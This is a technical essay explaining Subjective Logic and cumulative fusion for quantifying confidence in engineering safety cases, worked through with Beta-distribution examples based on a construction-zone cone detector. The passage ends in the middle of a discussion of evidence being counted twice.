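# Subjective Logic for Quantitative Confidence in Safety Cases: Opinions, Cumulative Fusion and Refutation

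## Safety cases and the question of how confident to be

Subjective Logic is a method of calculating with uncertain claims. It assigns four numbers to a claim, rather than the single number used in ordinary probability theory, and one of the four represents how much is still unknown. Since about 2015, a number of safety engineers have used it to calculate how strongly the evidence in a safety case supports the conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers security and other properties.

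Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, traces the modern safety case to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. British law now requires a safety case for offshore platforms, and the Canadian nuclear regulator will not license a plant without one. Carmakers write them to comply with standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of a vehicle's electronics and software. Diemert wants an argument as well as a careful engineering process because process is only a proxy. A company can comply with such standards without ever showing that its software has any particular property. Engineers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable AI models as well, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how far to believe them.

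### A small safety case

Take a car with an assistant for highway construction zones. A camera feeds a machine-learned detector, and the detector has to find the traffic cones. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such a detector as their running example. A pared-down safety case for it, with an imaginary data review thrown in, might go like this:

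- **Top claim:** the cone detector is acceptably safe for use in highway construction zones.
  - **Sub-claim:** the detector finds enough of the cones. *Evidence:* in testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106.
  - **Sub-claim:** the training and test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. *Evidence:* a review of the dataset.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is what the author cites at the lowest level of the argument, such as test results, analyses and inspection records.

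Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). Four GSN elements are enough to draw the argument for the cone detector.

| GSN element | Shape | Meaning | In the cone example |
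| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The detector finds enough of the cones" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Argue over the weaknesses of the model and of the data |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Test report: 2,334 found, 106 missed |
| Assumption | Oval with an "A" | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | All important weaknesses lie in the model or the data |

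Arrows connect the shapes and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. By drawing arrows from the top goal to the two below it, the author asserts that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the top claim. They may not be enough, for instance because the assumption in the last row could easily be false. A dirty lens can hide cones from a good detector trained on good data.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and that readers have to decide for themselves how far they believe it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, add that GSN has no rule for deriving confidence. Experts have to judge whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or only one, and what to do when two pieces of evidence conflict.

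### Risk and confidence

The cone detector missed about 4.3% of the cones in testing. That figure bears on risk, because a missed cone can lead to a crash. How far to trust the figure is a separate question. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines risk as expected loss and confidence as the probable truth of a claim. The two can vary separately, since an engineer may be quite sure that a machine is dangerous or have only a vague idea that it is harmless.

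They list several ways in which a test result can mislead. The testers may have run the wrong version of the software, the test cases may have missed part of the requirements, or the reference for correct answers may be faulty. These problems affect how much we can trust the 4.3% figure, but not how often the car will hit something. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps in knowledge assurance deficits. They proposed that engineers write two linked arguments, one about the hazards and one about the reasons for trusting the first. They kept the second argument in words and let others add numbers if they thought it would help.

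Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, think numbers can help, within limits. They treat confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and keep this separate from any probability inside the claim. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that "the pump fails less than once in a thousand demands" is true. The failure rate describes chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), while the 90% describes the assessor's incomplete knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

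They also give one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. A number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers expressed serious worries in words about the shuttle's rubber seals in the cold, while managers relied on quantitative risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Challenger is the more awkward precedent for putting a confidence figure on a safety case, because the numbers made things worse.

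### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

Suppose an engineer reports a probability of 0.5 that a detector will pass its next test. Perhaps nobody has tested it yet, and 0.5 is just the starting point for someone who has no idea. Or perhaps the detector has passed 500 of 1,000 tests.

These cases call for different decisions. If no tests have been run, it is sensible to run some, because even a handful would be informative. After 1,000 tests, there is little point in running more, because the detector fails half the time and needs to be fixed. A manager who sees only "0.5" in a report cannot tell whether to order tests or a repair.

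John Maynard Keynes wrote of the "weight" of an argument, meaning how much relevant evidence it rests on, rather than which way that evidence points. Karl Popper turned the same idea into a paradox. The probability of heads on an unfamiliar coin is one half before anyone tosses it, and it is still one half after a very long and perfectly balanced series of tosses. If that probability fully described a person's knowledge, the person would have learned nothing from the tosses. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, answers Popper by building on the philosopher Henry Kyburg's suggestion to let the probability be imprecise and measure the weight of the evidence by the degree of imprecision.

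Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, observe that nobody can tell from a number how someone arrived at it. If an analyst uses a model to compute a result from ten such numbers, nobody can tell from the result which of the ten were guesses. According to Hafver and colleagues, this is why many researchers moved to extensions of probability theory such as Subjective Logic and the older Dempster-Shafer theory, which allow part of a person's belief to stay uncommitted. Their own method instead drops the numbers and sorts claims into true, false and uncertain.

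### Bayesian updating for a claim and for a rate

Before giving up on ordinary probability, though, it is worth seeing how much it can do. Bayesian updating means revising a probability in the light of evidence by Bayes' rule. For a claim C that is true or false, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C)]

Let C be the claim "the detector finds enough of the cones", and suppose an engineer is initially 80% confident in C. The team then takes the car on a test drive. The engineer estimates that a good enough detector would pass this drive 98% of the time, and that an inadequate one would still pass 60% of the time because the drive is fairly easy.

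If the detector passes, the top of the fraction is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 and the bottom is 0.784 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.904, so confidence rises from 0.80 to about 0.87. If the detector fails, the top is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 and the bottom is 0.016 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.096, so confidence falls to about 0.17.

So under Bayes' rule, a failure can lower the engineer's confidence in the detector much more than a pass raises it. This follows, without any special penalty, from the engineer's view that a good detector would hardly ever fail such an easy drive.

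The drawback is that somebody has to supply the 98% and the 60%, and for most safety evidence there is no table of such figures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend estimating them anyway, because the ratio between them measures how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They use the logarithm of the ratio, a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good. Here the ratio for a pass is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, so a pass is rather weak evidence.

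Often the unknown is a rate θ, such as the share of cones that the detector finds. A Bayesian then needs a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the usual choice is the Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). When α and β are both 1, the exponents are 0 and the density is flat, so under Beta(1, 1) every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

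Now suppose we observe r successes and s failures, each independent of the others given θ. The probability of this record is proportional to θ^r × (1−θ)^s. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting density, which adds the exponents and gives Beta(1+r, 1+s). So the update just adds the new counts to the old ones. The mean of the new distribution is (r+1)/(r+s+2), which is known as Laplace's rule of succession.

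Suppose nine of ten camera frames are fine and one has a fault. Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 10/12, or 0.83. Ten more frames without a fault make it Beta(20, 2), with a mean of 0.91. The order of the frames does not matter, and the failure stays in the count but affects the mean less as successes accumulate.

Here is what the Beta distribution does with the two versions of 0.5:

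| | No tests | 500 passes, 500 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(501, 501) |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.016 |
| Central 95% range | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Mean after ten more passes | 0.92 | 0.505 |

If a Bayesian reports the distribution, or just its mean and standard deviation, readers can distinguish ignorance from a thousand mixed results. They cannot do so from the mean alone.

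The claims in a safety case are true or false, so we have to define "enough of the cones" before we can turn an estimated rate into confidence in a claim. With a flat prior, the cone detector's counts give Beta(2335, 107), whose mean is 0.956. From this same distribution, the probability that the claim is true is about 0.93 if "enough" means at least 95%, but only about 0.18 if it means at least 96%. Both figures are too extreme because they treat every cone as an independent trial, although cones in the same picture share the same light and camera angle. The test therefore provides less evidence than 2,440 independent trials would, and allowing for that would lower the 0.93 and raise the 0.18.

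### What Subjective Logic would have to add

In Subjective Logic, an engineer describes a claim with an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution. Herd and Heinemann accept that probability theory can also express second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about a probability, by putting a distribution over that probability. So the ability to distinguish a 0.5 that reflects ignorance from a 0.5 based on extensive testing cannot be the reason to switch from probability theory to Subjective Logic.

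The reasons Herd and Heinemann give are more practical. Uncertainty stays visible at every claim in the argument, and ready-made operators combine, negate and challenge opinions, so an auditor can follow each step. The operators also allow departures from Bayes' rule, and Herd and Heinemann deliberately use a rule they describe as explicitly non-Bayesian. They want confidence in the cone detector to rise slowly while a monitor in the moving car finds no violation, and to drop at once when it reports one.

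What does an engineer gain and lose by replacing a probability with an opinion, and Bayes' rule with operators that somebody chose? Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, so anyone who accepts the starting probability and the likelihoods has to accept the answer. Part of the loss is that a chosen operator has no such backing, so its designers must argue separately that the number it produces should be used in a decision about safety.

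## 1976 to 2016: the subjective opinion and its four numbers

Subjective Logic takes its way of representing ignorance from Dempster-Shafer theory, also called belief theory. The theory began in the 1960s, when the statistician Arthur Dempster developed a framework of upper and lower bounds on probabilities. Glenn Shafer extended this framework in his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976).

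In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of all outcomes have to add up to 1, so even someone with no idea about an outcome has to give it a number. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a person instead spreads one unit of "belief mass" over sets of outcomes. Mass on a single outcome is belief in that outcome, while mass on a larger set is belief that the truth lies somewhere in the set when the person cannot say where. Someone who knows nothing puts the whole unit on the set of all outcomes.

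Audun Jøsang set out Subjective Logic in the 2001 paper *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* and applied it there to a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An observer puts a mass of 1/3 on "red", 2/3 on "black or yellow" and nothing on black alone. So belief in black is 0, disbelief in black is 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 is uncommitted. If we read these numbers as bounds, the probability of drawing a black ball lies between 0 and 2/3.

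### What Jøsang kept and what he added

Jøsang (2016) recalls in *Subjective Logic* that he came up with the idea in 1996, as a doctoral student who needed a formal representation of trust and could not find an adequate one. He kept the uncommitted mass from belief theory but dropped the upper and lower probability bounds, because he thinks that if nobody can determine the probability of a real event with certainty, nobody can determine its bounds either.

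Without bounds, Jøsang needed another way to turn belief mass into a usable probability, so he added a base rate. In the urn, the uncommitted 2/3 covers two colors and nothing favors either, so black gets half of it. The probability of black is therefore 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as for red. In 2001 he called such a share of the uncommitted mass the "relative atomicity" and calculated it by counting outcomes. In later versions it can be any prior probability.

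Ellsberg found that most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Jøsang ranks opinions by their probability and breaks ties in favor of the one with less uncertainty. This yields both of the popular choices, and he concludes that they are rational, but he supports the tie-break with Ellsberg's finding about what people prefer.

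Jøsang also gave every opinion an owner. Two engineers can hold different opinions about the same claim, and one can discount the other's opinion according to how reliable they believe the other to be. For example, if a witness holds the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the judge's belief in the witness's reliability is 0.9, the judge's resulting opinion is (0.81, 0, 0.19). If the judge has no belief in the witness's reliability, the testimony leaves the judge completely uncertain rather than convinced of the opposite.

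The last addition was a link to the Beta distribution, which allows engineers to calculate an opinion from test results.

### The opinion and the triangle

An opinion about a claim x consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, written (b, d, u, a):

- b, the belief, is the mass in support of x being true.
- d, the disbelief, is the mass in support of x being false.
- u, the uncertainty, is the mass not committed either way.
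- a, the base rate, is the probability of x before any evidence.

The first three always satisfy b + d + u = 1. The base rate stands outside this sum and only matters when someone needs a single number, the projected probability:

P = b + a·u

The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favor of the claim. In *Subjective Logic*, a draft of the later book, Jøsang (2013) gives the example (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6), which has a projected probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

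He draws opinions as points in an equilateral triangle, with disbelief at the bottom left, belief at the bottom right and uncertainty at the top. The height of a point shows its uncertainty, and the bottom edge is a scale of probabilities from 0 to 1. A line from the top corner to the base rate on this scale gives the direction of projection. A parallel line from the opinion meets the scale at the projected probability, b + a·u. This second line is longer for more uncertain opinions, and an opinion with no uncertainty is already on the scale at its projected probability.

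An opinion with u = 1 is vacuous. It sits in the top corner, and its projected probability is the base rate. An opinion with u = 0 is dogmatic, and its projected probability equals b. Jøsang chose the word "dogmatic" because he thinks it arrogant to claim no uncertainty about the real world when the notation can express it. He does not apply this criticism to ordinary probabilities, since someone who reports only a probability cannot show uncertainty about it.

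The negation of an opinion is the same person's opinion that the claim is false, written (d, b, u, 1−a). Belief and disbelief swap, and uncertainty stays the same because someone who knows little about whether a detector works knows equally little about whether it fails. The base rate must become 1−a so that the projected probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to 1.

In Subjective Logic, Jøsang assumes that a claim is precise and only our knowledge of it is incomplete. Subjective Logic therefore differs from fuzzy logic, which handles vague statements such as "the road is rather wet".

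### From test counts to an opinion

Suppose a team has observed r successes and s failures. As in ordinary Bayesian updating, they start from a Beta distribution and add the counts. Jøsang writes the starting distribution as Beta(aW, (1−a)W). Its mean is the base rate a. The prior weight W works like a number of imaginary observations, of which a share a were successes. After the tests the distribution is:

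Beta(r + aW, s + (1−a)W)

Its mean is (r + aW)/(r + s + W), which we can split into two parts:

r/(r + s + W) + a × W/(r + s + W)

Jøsang requires this mean to equal the projected probability b + a·u. He also wants belief to grow with the successes, disbelief to grow with the failures, and uncertainty to shrink as evidence of either kind comes in. These conditions do not quite force a unique answer. But if we add that b and u must not depend on the base rate, the two expressions have to match part by part. If N stands for the total r + s + W, which includes the imaginary observations, the result is:

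- b = r/N
- d = s/N
- u = W/N

The mapping can also be inverted when u is not 0, giving r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. A dogmatic opinion (u = 0) would correspond to an infinite number of observations.

With 18 successes, no failures, W = 2 and a = 0.5, the opinion has b = 18/20 = 0.9, d = 0 and u = 2/20 = 0.1. The projected probability is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, which is also the mean of Beta(19, 1). Setting W = 2 and a = 0.5 makes the starting distribution flat, so the projected probability matches Laplace's rule of succession for any counts.

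If each trial is one cone, the 0.95 is an estimate of the detection rate, and confidence in a claim about that rate is a separate figure. Under the same Beta(19, 1), the probability that the detector finds at least 90% of cones is 0.86, and the probability that it finds at least 95% is only 0.62. Herd and colleagues define r as the amount of positive evidence "for a claim", which works when each observation bears on the claim as a whole, but not when each observation is a single cone.

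### What the base rate and the prior weight do

Here are the same 18 successes with other settings:

| Base rate a | Prior weight W | (b, d, u) | Projected probability | Beta distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.95 | Beta(19, 1) |
| 0.1 | 2 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.91 | Beta(18.2, 1.8) |
| 0.9 | 2 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.99 | Beta(19.8, 0.2) |
| 0.5 | 10 | (0.64, 0, 0.36) | 0.82 | Beta(23, 5) |
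| 0.1 | 10 | (0.64, 0, 0.36) | 0.68 | Beta(19, 9) |

The base rate affects only the projected probability, in proportion to the uncertainty u. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the projected probability by 0.8 when there is no evidence, but by only 0.08 after 18 successes with W = 2.

Jøsang explains the need for a base rate with a medical example. A stranger walks into a clinic, and the doctor's opinion about whether this person has a certain infection is vacuous because there is no evidence yet. A base rate of 0.5 would imply that half of all strangers are infected, so the doctor should use the share of infected people in the population instead. For a new detector, the relevant population is much less clear. It could be all detectors that the company has built, or all machine-learned detectors that ever reached this stage of testing. When nothing better is available, Jøsang defaults to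 equal shares, which means 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim.

The prior weight W determines how fast uncertainty shrinks. Uncertainty falls to one half after W observations and to 0.1 after 9W, which is 18 tests if W = 2 and 90 if W = 10.

The usual argument for W = 2 is that it makes the starting distribution flat when the base rate is 0.5. When there are many possible outcomes, a flat start would require W to equal the number of outcomes. Jøsang advises against this, so even he does not apply flatness everywhere. With 100 possible outcomes and W = 100, an outcome that occurred in all of 100 trials would still have a probability of only about one half. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use W = 2 as a reasonable balance but say that the choice depends on the application.

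This freedom is uncomfortable in a safety case because the projected probability in the table ranges from 0.68 to 0.99 without anyone running or discarding a test. Engineers would need to justify both settings and fix them before seeing the results.

### Opinions without counts

Much of the evidence in a safety case, such as how closely a dataset resembles the roads where the car will drive, cannot be counted as successes and failures. For such evidence, Herd and colleagues suggest asking experts to choose from calibrated verbal categories for likelihood and confidence, and converting their answers to an opinion with a published table. The idea comes from *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005), which was written for intelligence analysts.

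Suppose a team's table translates "likely" as a projected probability of 0.8 and "fairly confident" as an uncertainty of 0.3, with a base rate of 0.5. Then belief is b = 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and disbelief is 1 − 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.05. If the expert instead answers "likely, with low confidence", and the table translates low confidence as an uncertainty of 0.6, then b = 0.5 and disbelief would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. With a base rate of 0.5, a projected probability of 0.8 allows an uncertainty of at most 0.4. An expert who has hardly any evidence and still thinks the claim likely must be starting from a higher base rate, and should state it.

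Converting an expert's opinion back into counts of successes and failures is a useful check. With W = 2, the opinion (0.65, 0.05, 0.3) is equivalent to about 4.3 successes and a third of a failure. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues assume (0.95, 0, 0.05) for how well each premise, if true, supports its conclusion, which is equivalent to 38 successes without a failure. An expert who considers their judgment weaker evidence than 38 successful tests without a failure should report more uncertainty.

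Pope and Jøsang ask analysts to assess the base rates separately, and to judge each hypothesis both assuming a piece of evidence is true and assuming it is false. One of their examples, from Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer, shows why. Inspectors detect krypton gas in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country. Krypton can be a sign of uranium enrichment, so an analyst may conclude that a nuclear program is likely. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas could well be there without a nuclear program.

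Claims about one-off events, which are true or false once and for all, raise a further difficulty. Jøsang's example is the claim that Oswald killed Kennedy. Someone who assigns 0.5 to belief and 0.5 to disbelief leaves 0 for uncertainty, but has no idea whether the claim is true and should assign 1 to uncertainty. For such claims, Jøsang therefore uses uncertainty maximisation, which increases uncertainty by reducing belief and disbelief until one of them reaches 0, while keeping the projected probability the same.

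Many safety claims are of this kind, and the conversion can change an opinion a lot. In one scenario, Herd and colleagues give a piece of evidence the opinion (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the evidence concerns a one-off question and the base rate is 0.5, Jøsang's conversion turns the opinion into (0.3, 0, 0.7). The projected probability stays at 0.65, but the uncertainty, u, rises from 0.1 to 0.7. An auditor who uses u to find weak spots in an argument would flag this evidence only after the conversion.

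### Are there two kinds of confidence?

Herd and colleagues say that Subjective Logic separates confidence into two complementary notions. First-order confidence is the degree of commitment to belief or disbelief, and it rises as u falls. Second-order confidence is the precision of that commitment, meaning how narrow the Beta distribution is. They consider having both an advantage for safety arguments.

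How separate are they? If W is fixed, u depends only on the total number of observations. The standard deviation of the Beta distribution, the usual measure of its width, follows from the same few numbers:

standard deviation = √[P(1−P) × u/(W + u)]

So once we know the opinion and W, the precision contains no further information. Still, the two notions can come apart, as these records show for a base rate of 0.5:

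| Record | W | (b, d, u) | Projected probability | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 successes | 2 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 18 successes, 1 failure | 2 | (0.857, 0.048, 0.095) | 0.905 | 0.063 |
| 9 successes, 9 failures | 2 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.109 |
| 90 successes | 10 | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.95 | 0.022 |

When a failure follows 18 successes, u falls slightly because there is one more observation, so first-order confidence, as Herd and colleagues define it, goes up. But the distribution becomes wider, so second-order confidence goes down. Herd and colleagues' statement that precision grows with independent observations is therefore true as a tendency, but a surprising observation can leave us less sure of the rate.

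The record with 18 successes and the record with 90 produce the same opinion, though the distribution for 90 successes is less than half as wide. The four numbers determine a Beta distribution only when W is known, so a safety case that reports opinions should also report W.

The terms for uncertainty are also confusing. In his 2016 book, Jøsang uses "first-order uncertainty" for an ordinary probability and "second-order uncertainty" for uncertainty about that probability, which is what u represents. Herd and colleagues class u as first-order. In the same paper, they use "second-order confidence" for confidence in the steps of an argument, which is different from the width of a distribution.

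*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, by Jøsang, Cho and Chen, more usefully separates "vacuity", a lack of evidence measured by u, from "dissonance", which arises when the evidence conflicts. Nine successes and nine failures leave little vacuity but a lot of dissonance. An engineer can read both directly from b, d and u, and should respond to vacuity with more tests and to dissonance with a repair.

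### Justification by example

In the foreword to Jøsang's 2016 book, Lance Kaplan objects to the whole tradition of belief theories. Kaplan, who has a background in signal processing and says openly that he sides with the Bayesians, argues that one can check a Bayesian method by simulation, to the extent that its model represents the real world. He knows of no such statistical check for belief theories. Their proponents usually justify them with "anecdotal examples", which he sees as one reason the ideas remain in dispute.

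The best-known dispute over Dempster's rule for combining evidence concerns an example from Lotfi Zadeh, a murder with three suspects. One witness assigns 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, and the other assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. The rule makes Paul guilty with certainty, although both witnesses thought his guilt very unlikely. Jøsang replies that the witnesses are at fault because they leave no room for uncertainty. If each witness moves 0.01 from the main suspect to uncertainty, the rule gives 0.49 each to Peter and Mary and 0.015 to Paul. This defense is reasonable, but it relies only on another example.

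Kaplan is more hopeful about Subjective Logic because it is linked to the Beta distribution and to the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. I think the reply succeeds completely for a single opinion calculated from counts.

A subjective opinion is another way of writing a Beta distribution, so anyone can simulate detectors with known success rates and check whether the distributions are as accurate as they should be.

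The correspondence between opinions and Beta distributions becomes approximate when a calculation combines several opinions. Jøsang tested this in 2001 with two vacuous opinions about independent claims, each with a base rate of 0.5. His rule for "both are true" gives a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.25, which corresponds to Beta(0.5, 1.5). The exact calculation, which multiplies two independent and uniformly distributed probabilities, gives a distribution with the same mean but a different shape, and a standard deviation of 0.22 rather than 0.25. He conceded that the rule or the mapping "could be imperfect", and described the result as a good approximation that improves as uncertainty falls. Kaplan also describes the operators as approximations to second-order Bayesian reasoning, expects that some may need adjusting, and wants researchers to find out when they fail.

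The Beta correspondence offers less support for opinions that come from experts. It converts "likely, and fairly confident" into a precise distribution, but it does not establish that the distribution is right. To check that, someone would have to compare many such judgments with what later turned out to be true.

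## 1998 to 2018: adding up evidence by cumulative fusion

A safety claim usually rests on several pieces of evidence. One team may test a cone detector on a closed track while another tests it on public roads, and each team forms its own opinion about the same claim. Subjective Logic combines such opinions with an operator from the paper that Jøsang first submitted in February 1998 and published in 2001. He called it the consensus operator and devoted a 2002 paper to it, *The consensus operator for combining beliefs*. He later renamed it cumulative fusion, which is written ⊕.

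In the 2001 paper, Jøsang imagines two people who watch a machine over two different periods and may reach different opinions because the machine may have behaved differently. He defines their consensus as the opinion of an imaginary third person who watched during both periods. To find it, we add up the successes and failures separately and convert the totals to an opinion. The name "consensus" was slightly misleading, since neither person has to compromise.

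If A holds the opinion (b_A, d_A, u_A) and B holds (b_B, d_B, u_B), the fused opinion is:

- b = (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A)/(u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)
- d = (d_A·u_B + d_B·u_A)/(u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)
- u = u_A·u_B/(u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)

Each person's belief gets multiplied by the other person's uncertainty, so the one who knows more has more influence.

### Why this amounts to adding counts

Assume that both opinions use the same prior weight W and the same base rate, and that neither has zero uncertainty. An opinion then stands for r = W·b/u successes and s = W·d/u failures. Adding A's successes to B's gives:

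r = W·b_A/u_A + W·b_B/u_B = W(b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A)/(u_A·u_B)

The failures have the same form, with d in place of b. To get back to an opinion, we need the total r + s + W. Belief and disbelief add up to 1 − u in each opinion, so:

r + s + W = W[(1−u_A)·u_B + (1−u_B)·u_A + u_A·u_B]/(u_A·u_B) = W(u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)/(u_A·u_B)

Dividing r, s and W by this total gives the three formulas above.

For example, suppose the detector passed all 18 track tests and all 10 road tests. With W = 2, the track team's opinion is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the road team's is (0.833, 0, 0.167). The denominator is 0.1 + 0.167 − 0.017 = 0.25. Belief is (0.9 × 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.1)/0.25 = 0.933, and uncertainty is 0.017/0.25 = 0.067. So:

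(0.9, 0, 0.1) ⊕ (0.833, 0, 0.167) = (0.933, 0, 0.067)

The counts confirm this. There are 28 successes in total, and 28/30 = 0.933, while 2/30 = 0.067.

Bayesian updating gives the same answer. With a base rate of 0.5, the prior is Beta(1, 1). The track tests update it to Beta(19, 1), and the road tests update that to Beta(29, 1), whose mean of 0.967 equals the projected probability of the fused opinion. Adding the parameters of the two teams' distributions, Beta(19, 1) and Beta(11, 1), would give Beta(30, 2), which counts the prior twice.

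Cumulative fusion only adds counts, so it gives the same result in any order, and a vacuous opinion changes nothing. It also has no special penalty for failures. A single failure corresponds to the opinion (0, 0.333, 0.667). Fusing this with (0.9, 0, 0.1) gives (0.857, 0.048, 0.095), as if the team had counted 18 successes and one failure together.

W does not appear in the formula, which Jøsang takes in the 2013 draft of his book as evidence that the rule rests on classical statistics rather than on arbitrary choices. This is right about the formula, but the opinions it combines still depend on W. Both 18 successes with W = 2 and 90 successes with W = 10 produce the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). Fusing them gives (0.947, 0, 0.053). The combined 108 successes should give (0.982, 0, 0.018) with W = 2, or (0.915, 0, 0.085) with W = 10, so the fused opinion is wrong under either convention.

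The proof also depends on the mapping between opinions and counts, which critics have attacked. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, allege defects in the fusion rule and problems in the link between opinions and Beta distributions. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, interpret the critics' main complaint as being that several mappings were in use and it was unclear which was valid. They reply that Jøsang's 2016 book settles on a single mapping, but add that the criticisms deserve to be taken seriously. Once the mapping is fixed, the algebra above is beyond dispute, but it is still an open question whether the evidence in a given safety case behaves like counts that can be added.

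Dempster's rule, an older rule from belief theory for the same job, multiplies the witnesses' uncertainties. For two witnesses who both hold (0.9, 0, 0.1), it gives (0.99, 0, 0.01), while cumulative fusion gives (0.947, 0, 0.053). Converted to counts with W = 2, Dempster's rule turns two sets of 18 successes into 198. This would make sense if 0.1 were the probability that a witness knows nothing, since both would then know nothing only 1% of the time. If the 0.1 reflects a limited number of tests, the result is far too confident, which is why Jøsang prefers his own rule.

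### Unequal base rates and opinions without uncertainty

The two teams may also start from different base rates. Jøsang then takes an average, weighted by each team's number of observations:

a = [a_A·u_B + a_B·u_A − (a_A + a_B)·u_A·u_B]/(u_A + u_B − 2·u_A·u_B)

If both opinions are vacuous, he uses the plain average of the two base rates. Suppose the track team used a base rate of 0.5 and the road team 0.1. The fused base rate is (18 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1)/28 = 0.36, and the projected probability is 0.957, compared with 0.967 if both had used 0.5.

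Jøsang reasons that whoever has the most evidence should also know the range of possible outcomes best. He admits that the formula comes from "technical considerations" and not from a statistical analysis. The formula is odd because a base rate is supposed to be the probability before any evidence, but here it depends on how much evidence each team collected. A Bayesian would insist on one prior for one claim. Engineers can avoid the problem by agreeing on a base rate before they fuse anything.

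A dogmatic opinion is one with no uncertainty (u = 0). If A's opinion is dogmatic and B's is not, cumulative fusion returns A's opinion unchanged, however many tests B has run. So if an expert writes u = 0 for a claim in a safety case, later test results cannot change the fused opinion.

If both opinions are dogmatic, the formula gives 0/0. In 2001 Jøsang ruled this case out. He interpreted uncertainty as room for influence, and two people who have none cannot influence each other. By 2013 he had defined the result as a limit. As both uncertainties shrink towards zero, the fused belief approaches a weighted average in which A's weight is u_B/(u_A + u_B). If A believes 0.9, B believes 0.5, and A's uncertainty is always half of B's, then A's weight is 2/3 and the limit is 0.767.

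Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, reverses these weights, putting each source's own uncertainty in the numerator. In the example, this would give 0.633 and favor the source with less evidence. Only the 2013 version follows from the fusion formula. The slip makes no difference if all the dogmatic sources get equal weight, which is what Jøsang suggests.

Van der Heijden and his co-authors found a related error in the formula for more than two sources, which Jøsang, Wang and Zhang had published in 2017. The formula multiplies each source's belief by the uncertainties of all the other sources. If two of three sources are dogmatic, all of these products are zero, and so is the denominator. The 2017 paper applied the ordinary formula even in this case, and so divided by zero. The error came to light when David Köhler worked with a software implementation.

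Van der Heijden and colleagues use the ordinary formula only when every source has some uncertainty. If any sources are dogmatic, meaning they have no uncertainty, the method averages their opinions and discards the others. This is consistent, because a dogmatic opinion represents infinitely many observations, and any finite number is negligible by comparison. In a safety case, however, it means that two overconfident experts can cause a million test results to be discarded.

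### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the track team's opinion reaches the safety case by two routes, once in the test report and once in a summary by a manager who read the report. Fusing the opinion with itself gives:

(0.9, 0, 0.1) ⊕ (0.9, 0, 0.1) = (0.947, 0, 0.053)

The 18 successes now count as 36, and uncertainty has almost halved without a single new test. With ten copies, belief would reach 0.989.

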